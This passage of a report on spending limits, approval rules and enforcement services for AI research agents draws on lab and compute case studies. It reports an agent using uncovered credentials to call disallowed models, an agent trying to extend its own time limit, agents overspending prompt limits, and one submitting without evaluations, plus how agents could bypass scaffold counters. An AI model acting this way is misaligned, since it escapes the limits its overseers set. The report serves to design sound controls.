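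Stopping can be a problem too. A person can usually cancel a cloud job at any moment and lose only the unfinished work. A reaction that gives off heat may need stirring and cooling until it finishes, and cutting the power halfway could make it overheat. A limit on laboratory work should therefore leave enough of each resource to finish safely. If *b* is the amount left, *c* the amount the procedure needs and *s* the amount needed to shut down safely, the procedure should start only if

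> *c* + *s* ≤ *b*

Suppose a reaction takes four hours, cooling and cleaning take another hour, and the agent has the robot for four and a half hours. If the limit counted only the reaction time, the agent could start the reaction, and the next group would find a hot vessel in the robot.

### An agent that can measure but can't approve

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with limited authority over a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The instrument combines liquid chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample, with mass spectrometry, which helps identify them by mass. Each measurement uses one injection, a tiny amount of liquid from one well of a plate.

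Before a campaign starts, the agent drafts its limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the injection volume, the wells it may use and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approves these limits once and separately gives the agent permission to act. The agent can then choose a well, submit it, interpret the result and choose the next one without asking again. It can also repeat a failed measurement or end the campaign. It can't approve its own limits, use an unapproved method, add wells or delete records.

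Each request from the agent goes through several layers of software. The first compares the request with the approved limits and checks whether anyone has pressed the emergency stop. The next confirms that the sample exists and creates a record for the measurement. A program on the instrument's own computer then reserves the instrument, checks the method against an approved list and makes sure the queue has room. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

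The emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets a running injection finish. That seems sensible for a measurement lasting several minutes, though it wouldn't help if the running measurement were the problem. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues never used the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so it is untested there. The software also doesn't check whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, and the researchers suggest adding a separate safety agent to do this before a person approves the limits.

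### Twelve refusals in 465 tool calls

The goal of the campaign was to find the best way to turn a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed six oxidants at four doses each, chemists reviewed the plan, and people prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand. The agent ordered the measurements and worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

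The agent got usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate at the highest dose produced the most dye, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The other oxidants produced at most about 8% of that amount. Some of them used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made little dye, so an agent that measured only p-toluidine consumption would have chosen badly. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a separately made sample confirmed it.

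The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had no permission to act yet | 1 | An injection before the researcher allowed it |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| Agent repeated an identical request | 3 | A loop of resubmissions |
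| Well was already in the queue | 3 | Paying twice for the same measurement |
| Queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

The three repeated requests resemble the start of the accounting agent's 15,000-call loop, and a simple rule stopped them. Most of the refused requests would have wasted an injection or caused confusion, not damage. The campaign is good evidence that the software can handle routine conflicts, but it didn't test whether the software would stop a dangerous command.

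The injection limit could be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved campaign, so the new number was written directly into the campaign record. The agent didn't make this change, but anyone else with the same access could presumably have done so.

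The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But that count left out 12 other injections, which brought the instrument's total to 32. The agent had submitted 11 of those 12 one at a time before the campaign was approved. A group that wants to protect instrument time or a scarce sample would have to count every use of the instrument, including single measurements and tests.

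### Finding the best well with fewer injections

The physical campaign measured every well, so it couldn't show how good the agent's choices are when it can measure only some of them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with Claude Opus 5, using budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The table compares the agent's choices with random ones, which include the best well with probability *b*/28 for a budget of *b*.

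| Injections allowed | Campaigns in which the agent found the best well | Chance with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In a random order, the best of 28 wells comes at position (28 + 1)/2, or 14.5, on average. At 15 minutes per injection, reaching it 7.5 injections sooner saves nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning over a whole campaign, so it would still save time overall. On an instrument that took one minute per sample, the reasoning could take longer than the measurements it saved.

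Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues say that random choice isn't a fair baseline, because other methods could also use the plate's structure. The agent's prompt included which oxidant was in each row and that the doses increased from left to right. A fixed rule of measuring the highest dose of every oxidant first would have reached the best well within six injections, slightly sooner than the agent did. That rule is easy to recommend in hindsight, and it would have missed the best dose of an oxidant that works better when diluted. Still, a fair test would give the agent, a fixed schedule and a Bayesian optimiser the same information and budget.

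The simulator also returned the same result every time for a given well, and the original plate had only one well for each condition. For permanganate, the four doses gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the highest response. The dip at the third dose may reflect real chemistry or a badly prepared well, and only repeating the reactions could show which.

The agent had enough injections to measure the whole plate. It mostly worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at injection 21, later than a random order would on average. This was only one run, but the order could matter a lot in a laboratory. If the instrument had broken down after 15 injections, the agent would not have measured the best well.

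### Thirty-six thousand recipes and two spoiled plates

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a much larger project. GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated Boston laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds. Over the full six months, they tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The cheapest recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for another team's earlier recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

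It is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. The reported figures imply that the new mixture cost about $1,283 per litre, down from $1,676. More than four-fifths of that saving came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, the amounts of which were generally fixed by the standard protocol. After the third round, staff improved the extract and the DNA, and at around the same time they gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software and the other team's paper. All the researchers worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and they compared their recipe with the other team's published figures. The $422 covers only the ingredients in the final recipe, not the plates used to find it.

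A program checked each of GPT-5's designs before the robots ran it, using a fixed format that specified the plate layout, controls, number of repeats, available ingredients and permitted volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed this check. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions that moved the robots, and people prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 could therefore choose a useless recipe, but it couldn't make the robots move in ways the staff hadn't programmed.

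Two flawed designs still got through. In one, GPT-5 changed the volume of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the reactions exceeded their intended volume. The team updated the program to catch this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every reaction on that plate contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

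A standard plate tested 78 recipes four times each, so the two mistakes probably wasted about 600 reactions. They affected only 0.4% of the 480 plates, but that figure includes only fundamental flaws that the team noticed after running the plates. A design can waste materials without being so obviously wrong. The sugar plate also shows that a recipe can pass checks on format and volume and still make no chemical sense. A rule requiring a minimum amount of each essential ingredient would probably have caught the error.

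Sharing the laboratory affected the experiments as well. The reactions were meant to incubate for 20 hours, but some incubated for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Others incubated for six hours with shaking, depending on which incubator was free. GPT-5 received the actual incubation times only from the fourth round. Before that, it could have attributed an improvement to a recipe when the extra hours had caused it.

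### Self-checks and a reviewer who missed errors

AutoLabs relies more on language models to check their own work. The system, which Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (*AutoLabs*, 2026), turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats AutoLabs as part of a move towards catching an agent's errors before they reach physical experiments.

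One agent coordinates five others, which clarify the request, calculate quantities, arrange the vials, plan steps such as heating, and write the final procedure. The system then checks the procedure in one of two ways. In a guided check, the model looks for one common error at a time, such as the wrong arrangement of vials. In an unguided check, it reviews the whole procedure up to five times for any mistake. Ordinary code translates the result into the robot's file format, and a person must verify the procedure before the robot runs it.

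The prompt describes the robot's limits, but no separate program enforces them as Ginkgo's did. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can't guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations, where the model may lose track of its instructions.

They tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, comparing its procedures with ones written by hand. The best versions had an F1 score above 0.89 on complex syntheses that used several plates. F1 combines the share of the system's steps that are correct (*P*) with the share of the required steps that it includes (*R*):

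> F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If both shares are 0.89, a procedure that should have 40 steps will be missing about four of them and contain about four that don't belong. A missing label may not matter, but a missing stirring step can ruin a batch. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are several generations old, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

According to R&D World, the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. Most of the results therefore concern written procedures and don't cover physical problems such as a blocked tip or a powder that won't dissolve.

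The human review helped but was unreliable. R&D World reports that procedures improved a lot when an expert engineer worked with the system, but the expert still missed some absent stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate procedures than the system produced alone. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each error, they will catch all five errors in a procedure only about a third of the time. People are bad at spotting a missing line in a long list, but a program could easily check that every heated vial also has a stirring speed.

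### Paying and protecting participants

Human participants, like samples, require money and time, but they also have rights. They must agree to take part, and they can ask questions or leave. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Australian company Explore Science that used one online experiment with 288 people to write three psychology papers. The experiment tested visual memory and mental rotation, and participants also reported how vividly they form mental images.

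The researchers chose the tasks, and an ethics committee approved the studies. An agent calculated how many participants the first study needed, set requirements for age and eyesight, and drafted the study on Prolific, a recruitment website. The researchers checked the draft and launched it themselves, though the system could have done so with one more command. Two researchers monitored messages from participants throughout data collection. The agents had no access to names or other identifying details.

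The main text of the paper doesn't say who set the pay or who could stop the data collection. An agent trying to save money might offer too little, or ask for an hour of work when half an hour would be enough. A participant's distress can also be a reason to pause a study, even when the data are good. Wehr and colleagues list automatic limits on running time, storage, software packages and calls to outside services, all of which protect computers. Participants depended on the ethics committee and the researchers who were watching.

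The participants received about $4,500, or roughly $16 each, while the models cost about $114 per paper. Payments to participants made up about 93% of the combined cost of the three papers, so the agent's calculation of the sample size affected the cost far more than its token use did.

That calculation depends on a guess about how large the effect will be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of *r* with the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

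> *n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3

participants, where artanh *r* is close to *r* for small correlations. An expected correlation of 0.2 requires 194 people, and one of 0.1 requires about 780. At the same pay, the bill would rise from about $3,000 to $12,000. An agent that is too pessimistic will recruit people it doesn't need, while one that is too optimistic may use up many people's time without being able to answer its question.

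The third paper shows how a budget can change such a study. Its agent calculated that it needed 566 participants, but it used the 288 from the first study, 277 of whom provided usable data. This spared hundreds of people another experiment and saved about $8,800 at the same rate of pay. However, the study had only about half the participants the agent had calculated it needed, and the agent found almost no relationship between the abilities it compared.

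Expert reviewers found mistakes in all three papers, one of which gave different participant numbers in different sections. The researchers could correct these mistakes without going back to the participants. A fault in the task itself would have been much worse because it could have made all 288 sessions useless, so using tasks that other psychologists had already tested was a sensible precaution. An agent that designs its own task should probably try it on a few people before recruiting the rest.

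### Observed losses and plausible accidents

Ginkgo's two plates are the clearest losses that agents caused in these projects. The ethanol and detergent campaign described earlier also wasted real measurements, because its program treated a failed experiment as a very bad result. The two unusable wells in the dye experiment are not clearly the agent's fault, since people had transferred those samples by hand and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers. AutoLabs' missing stirring commands were mistakes in written procedures, and would have caused a loss only if the robot had carried out those procedures.

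Concern about more serious accidents so far rests on reasoning rather than reported cases in this literature. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that such systems could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. GPT-5's unit error left a plate without its ingredients, but the opposite error could call for a thousand times too much of a substance, which could start a fire if the substance were a strong oxidant. The dye experiment used only a fifth of a millilitre per reaction, so there was little material to react if something went wrong. Giving a robot small bottles is a crude limit, but it caps the amount the robot can dispense even when the software makes an error.

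Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe no damage to their instrument, but the agent submitted only 31 injections. Even if each injection had a 9% chance of causing damage, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 31. The true risk is probably far lower, since laboratories use such instruments every day. But ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 injections without damage. Laboratories may also be slower to publish an accident than a success.

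## Where must a spending limit sit for it to hold?

A spending limit holds only if the agent can't change it and can't make purchases that bypass it. In practice, this usually means a separate service that holds the keys to paid resources and makes purchases on the agent's behalf. Even then, the limit covers only spending that goes through the service. In a recent test of such a system, an agent spent money from an account the budget didn't cover.

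### Prompt, scaffold or separate service

A limit written in the prompt may influence how an agent plans, but it cannot stop the agent from overspending. Agents often exceed such limits, as the StableToolBench experiment showed.

The agent's own code can enforce a limit by adding up the spending and blocking further calls once the total reaches the limit. This takes very little code. Khan compared a four-line Python counter with his own 1,180-line library, and for a single agent neither exceeded its cap in 30 runs. But an agent that can edit files and run programs may be able to change the counter, or spend money through a program that the counter doesn't track. In 2024 Sakana AI reported that its research agent, The AI Scientist, had tried to lengthen its own time limit.

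A limit in the scaffold can still hold if none of the agent's actions can change it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that develops neural networks for steering spacecraft. The model can only propose an experiment or propose stopping, and an experiment can only change the values of certain training settings. A separate program, which the model can't edit, enforces the limits. Most general research agents couldn't work under these restrictions because they need to write and run their own code.

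A separate service avoids this conflict. It runs outside the agent's workspace, keeps the running total and holds the credentials. Suppose the film group gives its agent the key to a cloud account and puts a counter in the scaffold. If the agent writes a script that rents a processor directly, the counter doesn't record the cost. If only the service has the key, the same script can't rent anything.

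### Four checks before a job runs

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a service of this kind called Nexus. The project, Scientist World, turns published AI papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on a paper's method. Other agents, called builders, prepare these tasks by reproducing the papers' experiments without human supervision.

A builder can't start a computing job itself. It ends its turn by writing a short file that requests one, and Nexus lets the job run only if it meets four conditions:

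- The job fits within the project's remaining GPU-hours.
- It doesn't take the project over its limit on resources in use at the same time.
- It asks for a type of machine that the project may use.
- It stays within the time limit for a single job.

Suppose a project has 20 GPU-hours left and may use up to four GPUs at once, all of which are free. Nexus would refuse a request for two GPUs for 12 hours, because that could use 24 GPU-hours. It would also refuse five GPUs for two hours, which could use only 10 GPU-hours but exceeds the four-GPU limit. It would accept two GPUs for nine hours, which could use 18 GPU-hours.

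Nexus can also reduce waste in long jobs. At set intervals, it wakes the builder and shows it the latest logs, so the builder can cancel a job that has the wrong data path or is producing nonsense. If the builder doesn't respond, the job continues until it finishes or reaches its time limit.

The project's budget covers GPU-hours but not model tokens, and the builders read a median of 28 million tokens per paper. A provider's cap on one model might not limit that use, because the software switches to another model when the cap is reached. If a machine fails during a job, the system restarts the job from the beginning and doesn't count the interrupted attempt against the budget. That is fair to the builder, but the cluster may do more work than the budget shows.

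### A balance that the agent can see

*RSIGym* applies the same idea to money. Its agents improve AI systems by buying model training, data generation, evaluations and temporary computers. The platform holds the credentials for these services, while each agent gets a single key that works only for its own run.

Before each call, the service checks the agent's permissions and remaining balance. It then does the work and records the cost. The agent sees the cost of every call and the cost so far of any training in progress, and it can check its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the agent can't start anything else that costs money, and the platform stops any training run in progress.

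The platform's budget didn't cover the agent's own reasoning, which was billed to a separate account. In one run, an agent on Claude Opus 5 used the credentials for that account to send requests to models that the experiment didn't allow. Another AI agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, which cost about 6 cents in total. They left the run out of their results.

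The loss was trivial, but it didn't change the platform's own balance, so the platform's budget check could not have detected a much larger loss. A group that uses such a service needs a cap on every account the agent can reach, including the one that pays for the agent. It could also keep the credentials for those accounts outside the agent's workspace and use a small program to forward only permitted requests.

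### Setting hours aside

Nexus and RSIGym both record a job's cost when the job ends. A service that works this way also has to account for jobs that are still running.

Suppose a group has 100 GPU-hours and its agent requests three jobs at once, each for up to 40 GPU-hours. If the service checks each request only against recorded use, which is still zero, it admits all three jobs, and together they could use 120 GPU-hours.

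The overrun can be larger if the group has already used some of its budget. With a budget of *B*, at most *n* jobs at once and at most *m* GPU-hours per job, the total can reach

> *B* + (*n* − 1) × *m*

If the three requests arrive when the group has used 60 GPU-hours, each one still appears to fit, and the total could reach 180.

Reservation prevents this by setting aside each job's maximum before the job starts. Write *U* for the GPU-hours that finished jobs have used and *R* for those set aside for running jobs. The service admits a new job only if

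> *U* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*

The table follows the three requests, starting with an unused budget of 100.

| Event | Used | Set aside | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 asks for 40 and starts | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Job 2 asks for 40 and starts | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Job 3 asks for 40, and the service refuses it | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Job 1 finishes after using 25 | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Job 2 finishes after using 30 | 55 | 0 | 45 |
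| Job 3 asks again and starts | 55 | 40 | 5 |

Job 1 returns 15 unused GPU-hours and job 2 returns 10, which leaves enough for job 3. The agent could have started job 3 sooner by asking for 35 GPU-hours when job 1 finished.

The total stays within 100 only if the service stops each job at its maximum. For computing, a time limit is enough, since four GPUs can't use more than 40 GPU-hours in ten hours. The service also has to check the budget and reserve the hours in a single step. If it checks two requests before recording either, it may grant the same hours to both. Khan tested this with agents that handed out work in parallel. When they shared a counter without a lock, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. With a lock, or with either of two other safeguards, they never did.

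A large safety margin can prevent useful work. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of a model call. At five times the cost, an agent with 90 cents left couldn't make a 20-cent call, because the service would need to set aside a dollar. Counting tokens more precisely brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or about 15 to 28 minutes over 1,000 calls. Even a generous reservation can be too small for reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

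Sometimes nobody knows how much a job used, for example because the connection failed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, proposes charging the full reservation unless a better measurement is available. If the job definitely never started, the software releases the whole reservation. Charging the full reservation protects the budget, but a group that reserved 40 GPU-hours could be charged for all of them when its job crashed after one.

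Agents that delegate work need a similar rule. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that delegates work gives the helper part of its own allowance. An agent with $100 that gives $40 to each of two helpers has $20 left, so the three can't spend more than $100 between them. An earlier version of the software let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. That version also kept running after a dollar budget had reached zero. The developers fixed both faults, but a group that relies on a limit should test it by trying to exceed it with a small budget.

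### When may an agent stop early?

A cap on spending doesn't help when an agent stops too soon. In RSIGym, GPT-6 Sol spent only 6.5% of its budget across five benchmarks, and on two of them it submitted its final system without completing any trial evaluations. It had the lowest overall score of the six agents.

Jain and Linares limit both how long their agent can continue and how soon it can stop. Each experiment trains a network to steer a simulated spacecraft towards a target. The program ends the search if the agent reaches its performance goal, exceeds a cap on time, model costs or the number of experiments, or makes three failed or invalid proposals in a row. It also ends the search at a plateau, when none of the last six successful experiments beat the earlier best score by more than the normal variation between repeated runs.

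The agent can request to stop before any of this happens. The program allows this if the agent has reached the goal or has completed at least six experiments covering at least four different aspects of the training setup. It rejects any claim of success if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

A rule like this would have prevented GPT-6 Sol from submitting without an evaluation. It is less useful against shallow work, because it depends on the number of experiments rather than how well they test an idea, and because the agent decides which aspect each experiment belongs to. The TabPFN agent, which quickly rejected six approaches, might well have met the rule's conditions.

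The plateau rule can also end a search too soon. Suppose each new experiment has a 10% chance of producing a real improvement. Six experiments in a row will fail 53% of the time, even though further work would probably pay off. Waiting for 20 failures would reduce that chance to 12%, but a search with no improvements left to find would run 14 more experiments before stopping. The right number depends on how much of the budget each experiment uses, so a rule that suits a short simulation may allow too many failures for a week-long training run.

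### A capped bill and an uncapped computer

Deciding when to stop is harder when no number measures success. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. Earlier versions kept revising after the main work was done, which wasted money and sometimes made the papers worse. The current version limits the number of revisions and encourages the agents to stop and ask the researcher for direction when another round is likely to add little. Abdelmoneum and colleagues warn that a run can still spend a long time polishing a weak draft.

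They are also unusually clear about what their limits don't cover. The system caps spending on model calls and keeps a ledger, but the provider's bill may differ from the system's estimates. The system also limits how long experiments can run on the researcher's own computer, but generally not how much memory or processor capacity they use. An agent could therefore stay within a $40 budget while making a shared workstation unusable for everyone else.

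Researchers can reduce this risk by running the system in a container or on a cluster that enforces its own limits, but both are optional, as is human review of the agents' code before it runs. The system stores the ledger in the run's own folder. Without a container, the agents' experiments run under the same user account as the rest of the system, so file permissions alone probably wouldn't protect the ledger from a faulty program. Nexus separates its spending records from the agents' work more clearly by keeping them outside the builder's workspace.

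### What a hard limit leaves unsolved

A hard limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent waste below the cap. In Scientist World, each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used 0.4. A typical builder could have wasted more than 69 GPU-hours without reaching its limit. Across all 1,000 papers, the builders used 2,286 GPU-hours, about 3% of what the limits allowed.

The cap may still have been reasonable. Average use was 2.3 GPU-hours, nearly six times the median, so some papers needed much more than others. A cap of one GPU-hour would have stopped many of the more demanding reproductions. A group could keep the high cap and have someone review any project that passes, say, five GPU-hours.

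Raising a limit doesn't guarantee better research. RSIGym repeated four runs with $1,000 instead of $500. None of the agents spent the full amount. Three got better scores, two of them by less than three percentage points. The fourth spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower. With one run at each budget, chance could explain any of these differences.

The strongest objection to a hard limit is that it can stop work just before it succeeds. For example, in FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture for $405, well above the intended $300. A computing job that needs 44 GPU-hours would likewise fail at a limit of 40. Saving progress regularly makes a strict limit much less expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, finishing the job would cost $8 if its progress had been saved, but $88 if the group had to start again.

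Whoever decides on an extension should ignore the money already spent and ask whether the remaining work is worth its cost. The agent's forecast is a poor basis for that decision, because Lin and colleagues found that agents often expected to succeed even late in runs that failed. Measured progress, such as an error that is still falling, is probably a better reason to continue.

Someone also has to choose the limit and decide who can raise it. The right limit depends on the work. Abdelmoneum and colleagues estimate that their simplest mode costs $2 to $10 per run and their most expensive one $200 to $600, so a $50 cap would barely restrain the first and would stop the second before it finished. If a group raises the cap every time an agent reaches it, the cap alerts the group to the spending but doesn't limit it.

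Software can prevent an agent from approving its own request, but it can't ensure that someone considers the request properly. In Concordat, the model can request approval, but only the approver, a function supplied by the application's developer, can grant it. The developer could connect that function to a person or to a program that always agrees. People can also bypass the procedure, as the researcher running the dye experiment did when the injection limit changed without a new approval. A group should at least record who raised a limit and why, and the agent shouldn't have access to the account that can raise it.

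### Approval by price or by irreversibility

A group that wants a person to approve some of an agent's actions can select those actions by price or by whether they can be undone. Suppose the film group's agent makes 113 requests in a week. The table compares a rule that requires approval for anything over $50 with one that requires it for anything irreversible. All the figures are invented.

| Request | Number | Price each | Approvals by price | Approvals by irreversibility |
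|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short computing job | 60 | $4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long computing job | 6 | $80 | 6 | 0 |
| Film made from ordinary polymer | 40 | $15 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that uses up a rare sample | 5 | $15 | 0 | 5 |
| Deletion of old measurements | 2 | $0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 113 | | 6 | 7 |

At ten minutes per approval, each rule takes about an hour of staff time a week, but the two cover entirely different requests. Without approval, the agent could destroy a rare sample under the price rule or start any number of long computing jobs under the irreversibility rule. The DN42 operator's approval rule had a similar gap because it didn't cover renting servers.

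Lowering the price threshold to $10 would cover the rare samples, but staff would have to approve 51 requests, which would take eight and a half hours. The deletions would still not need approval, because they cost nothing. People who approve dozens of routine requests probably also read each one less carefully.

An agent can also stay below a price threshold on every purchase while spending a lot in total. The 40 ordinary films cost $600 together, more than the long computing jobs, but none needs approval. A daily or weekly limit on total spending would cover these purchases without requiring approval for each film.

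The two rules can be combined by counting everything the group would lose if the request turned out to be a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that a request is a mistake, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the review. Approval is worth requiring if

> *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5% of requests are mistakes, reviewers catch 80% of them, and each review costs $10 in staff time. Requiring approval then saves money only when a mistake could lose more than $250. Reviewing an $80 computing job would save $3.20 on average, less than the review costs. A test on a rare sample costs only $15, but if replacing the sample would take $3,000 worth of work, reviewing the test would save $120 on average.

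This calculation doesn't work for losses that have no sensible price, such as harm to a study participant or the loss of data that nobody could collect again. For these, a short list of actions that always need approval is more practical. The list has to be specific, because almost every laboratory action uses something up, and a rule covering all of them would require a reviewer to approve almost everything the agent does in the lab.

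Approval also takes time. A request made on a Friday evening may wait until Monday, and the film group could lose its slot on the robot. Researchers can avoid much of this delay by approving a whole set of actions in advance, as in the dye experiment. One decision then replaces dozens, but the reviewer has to foresee what the agent might do with that permission.
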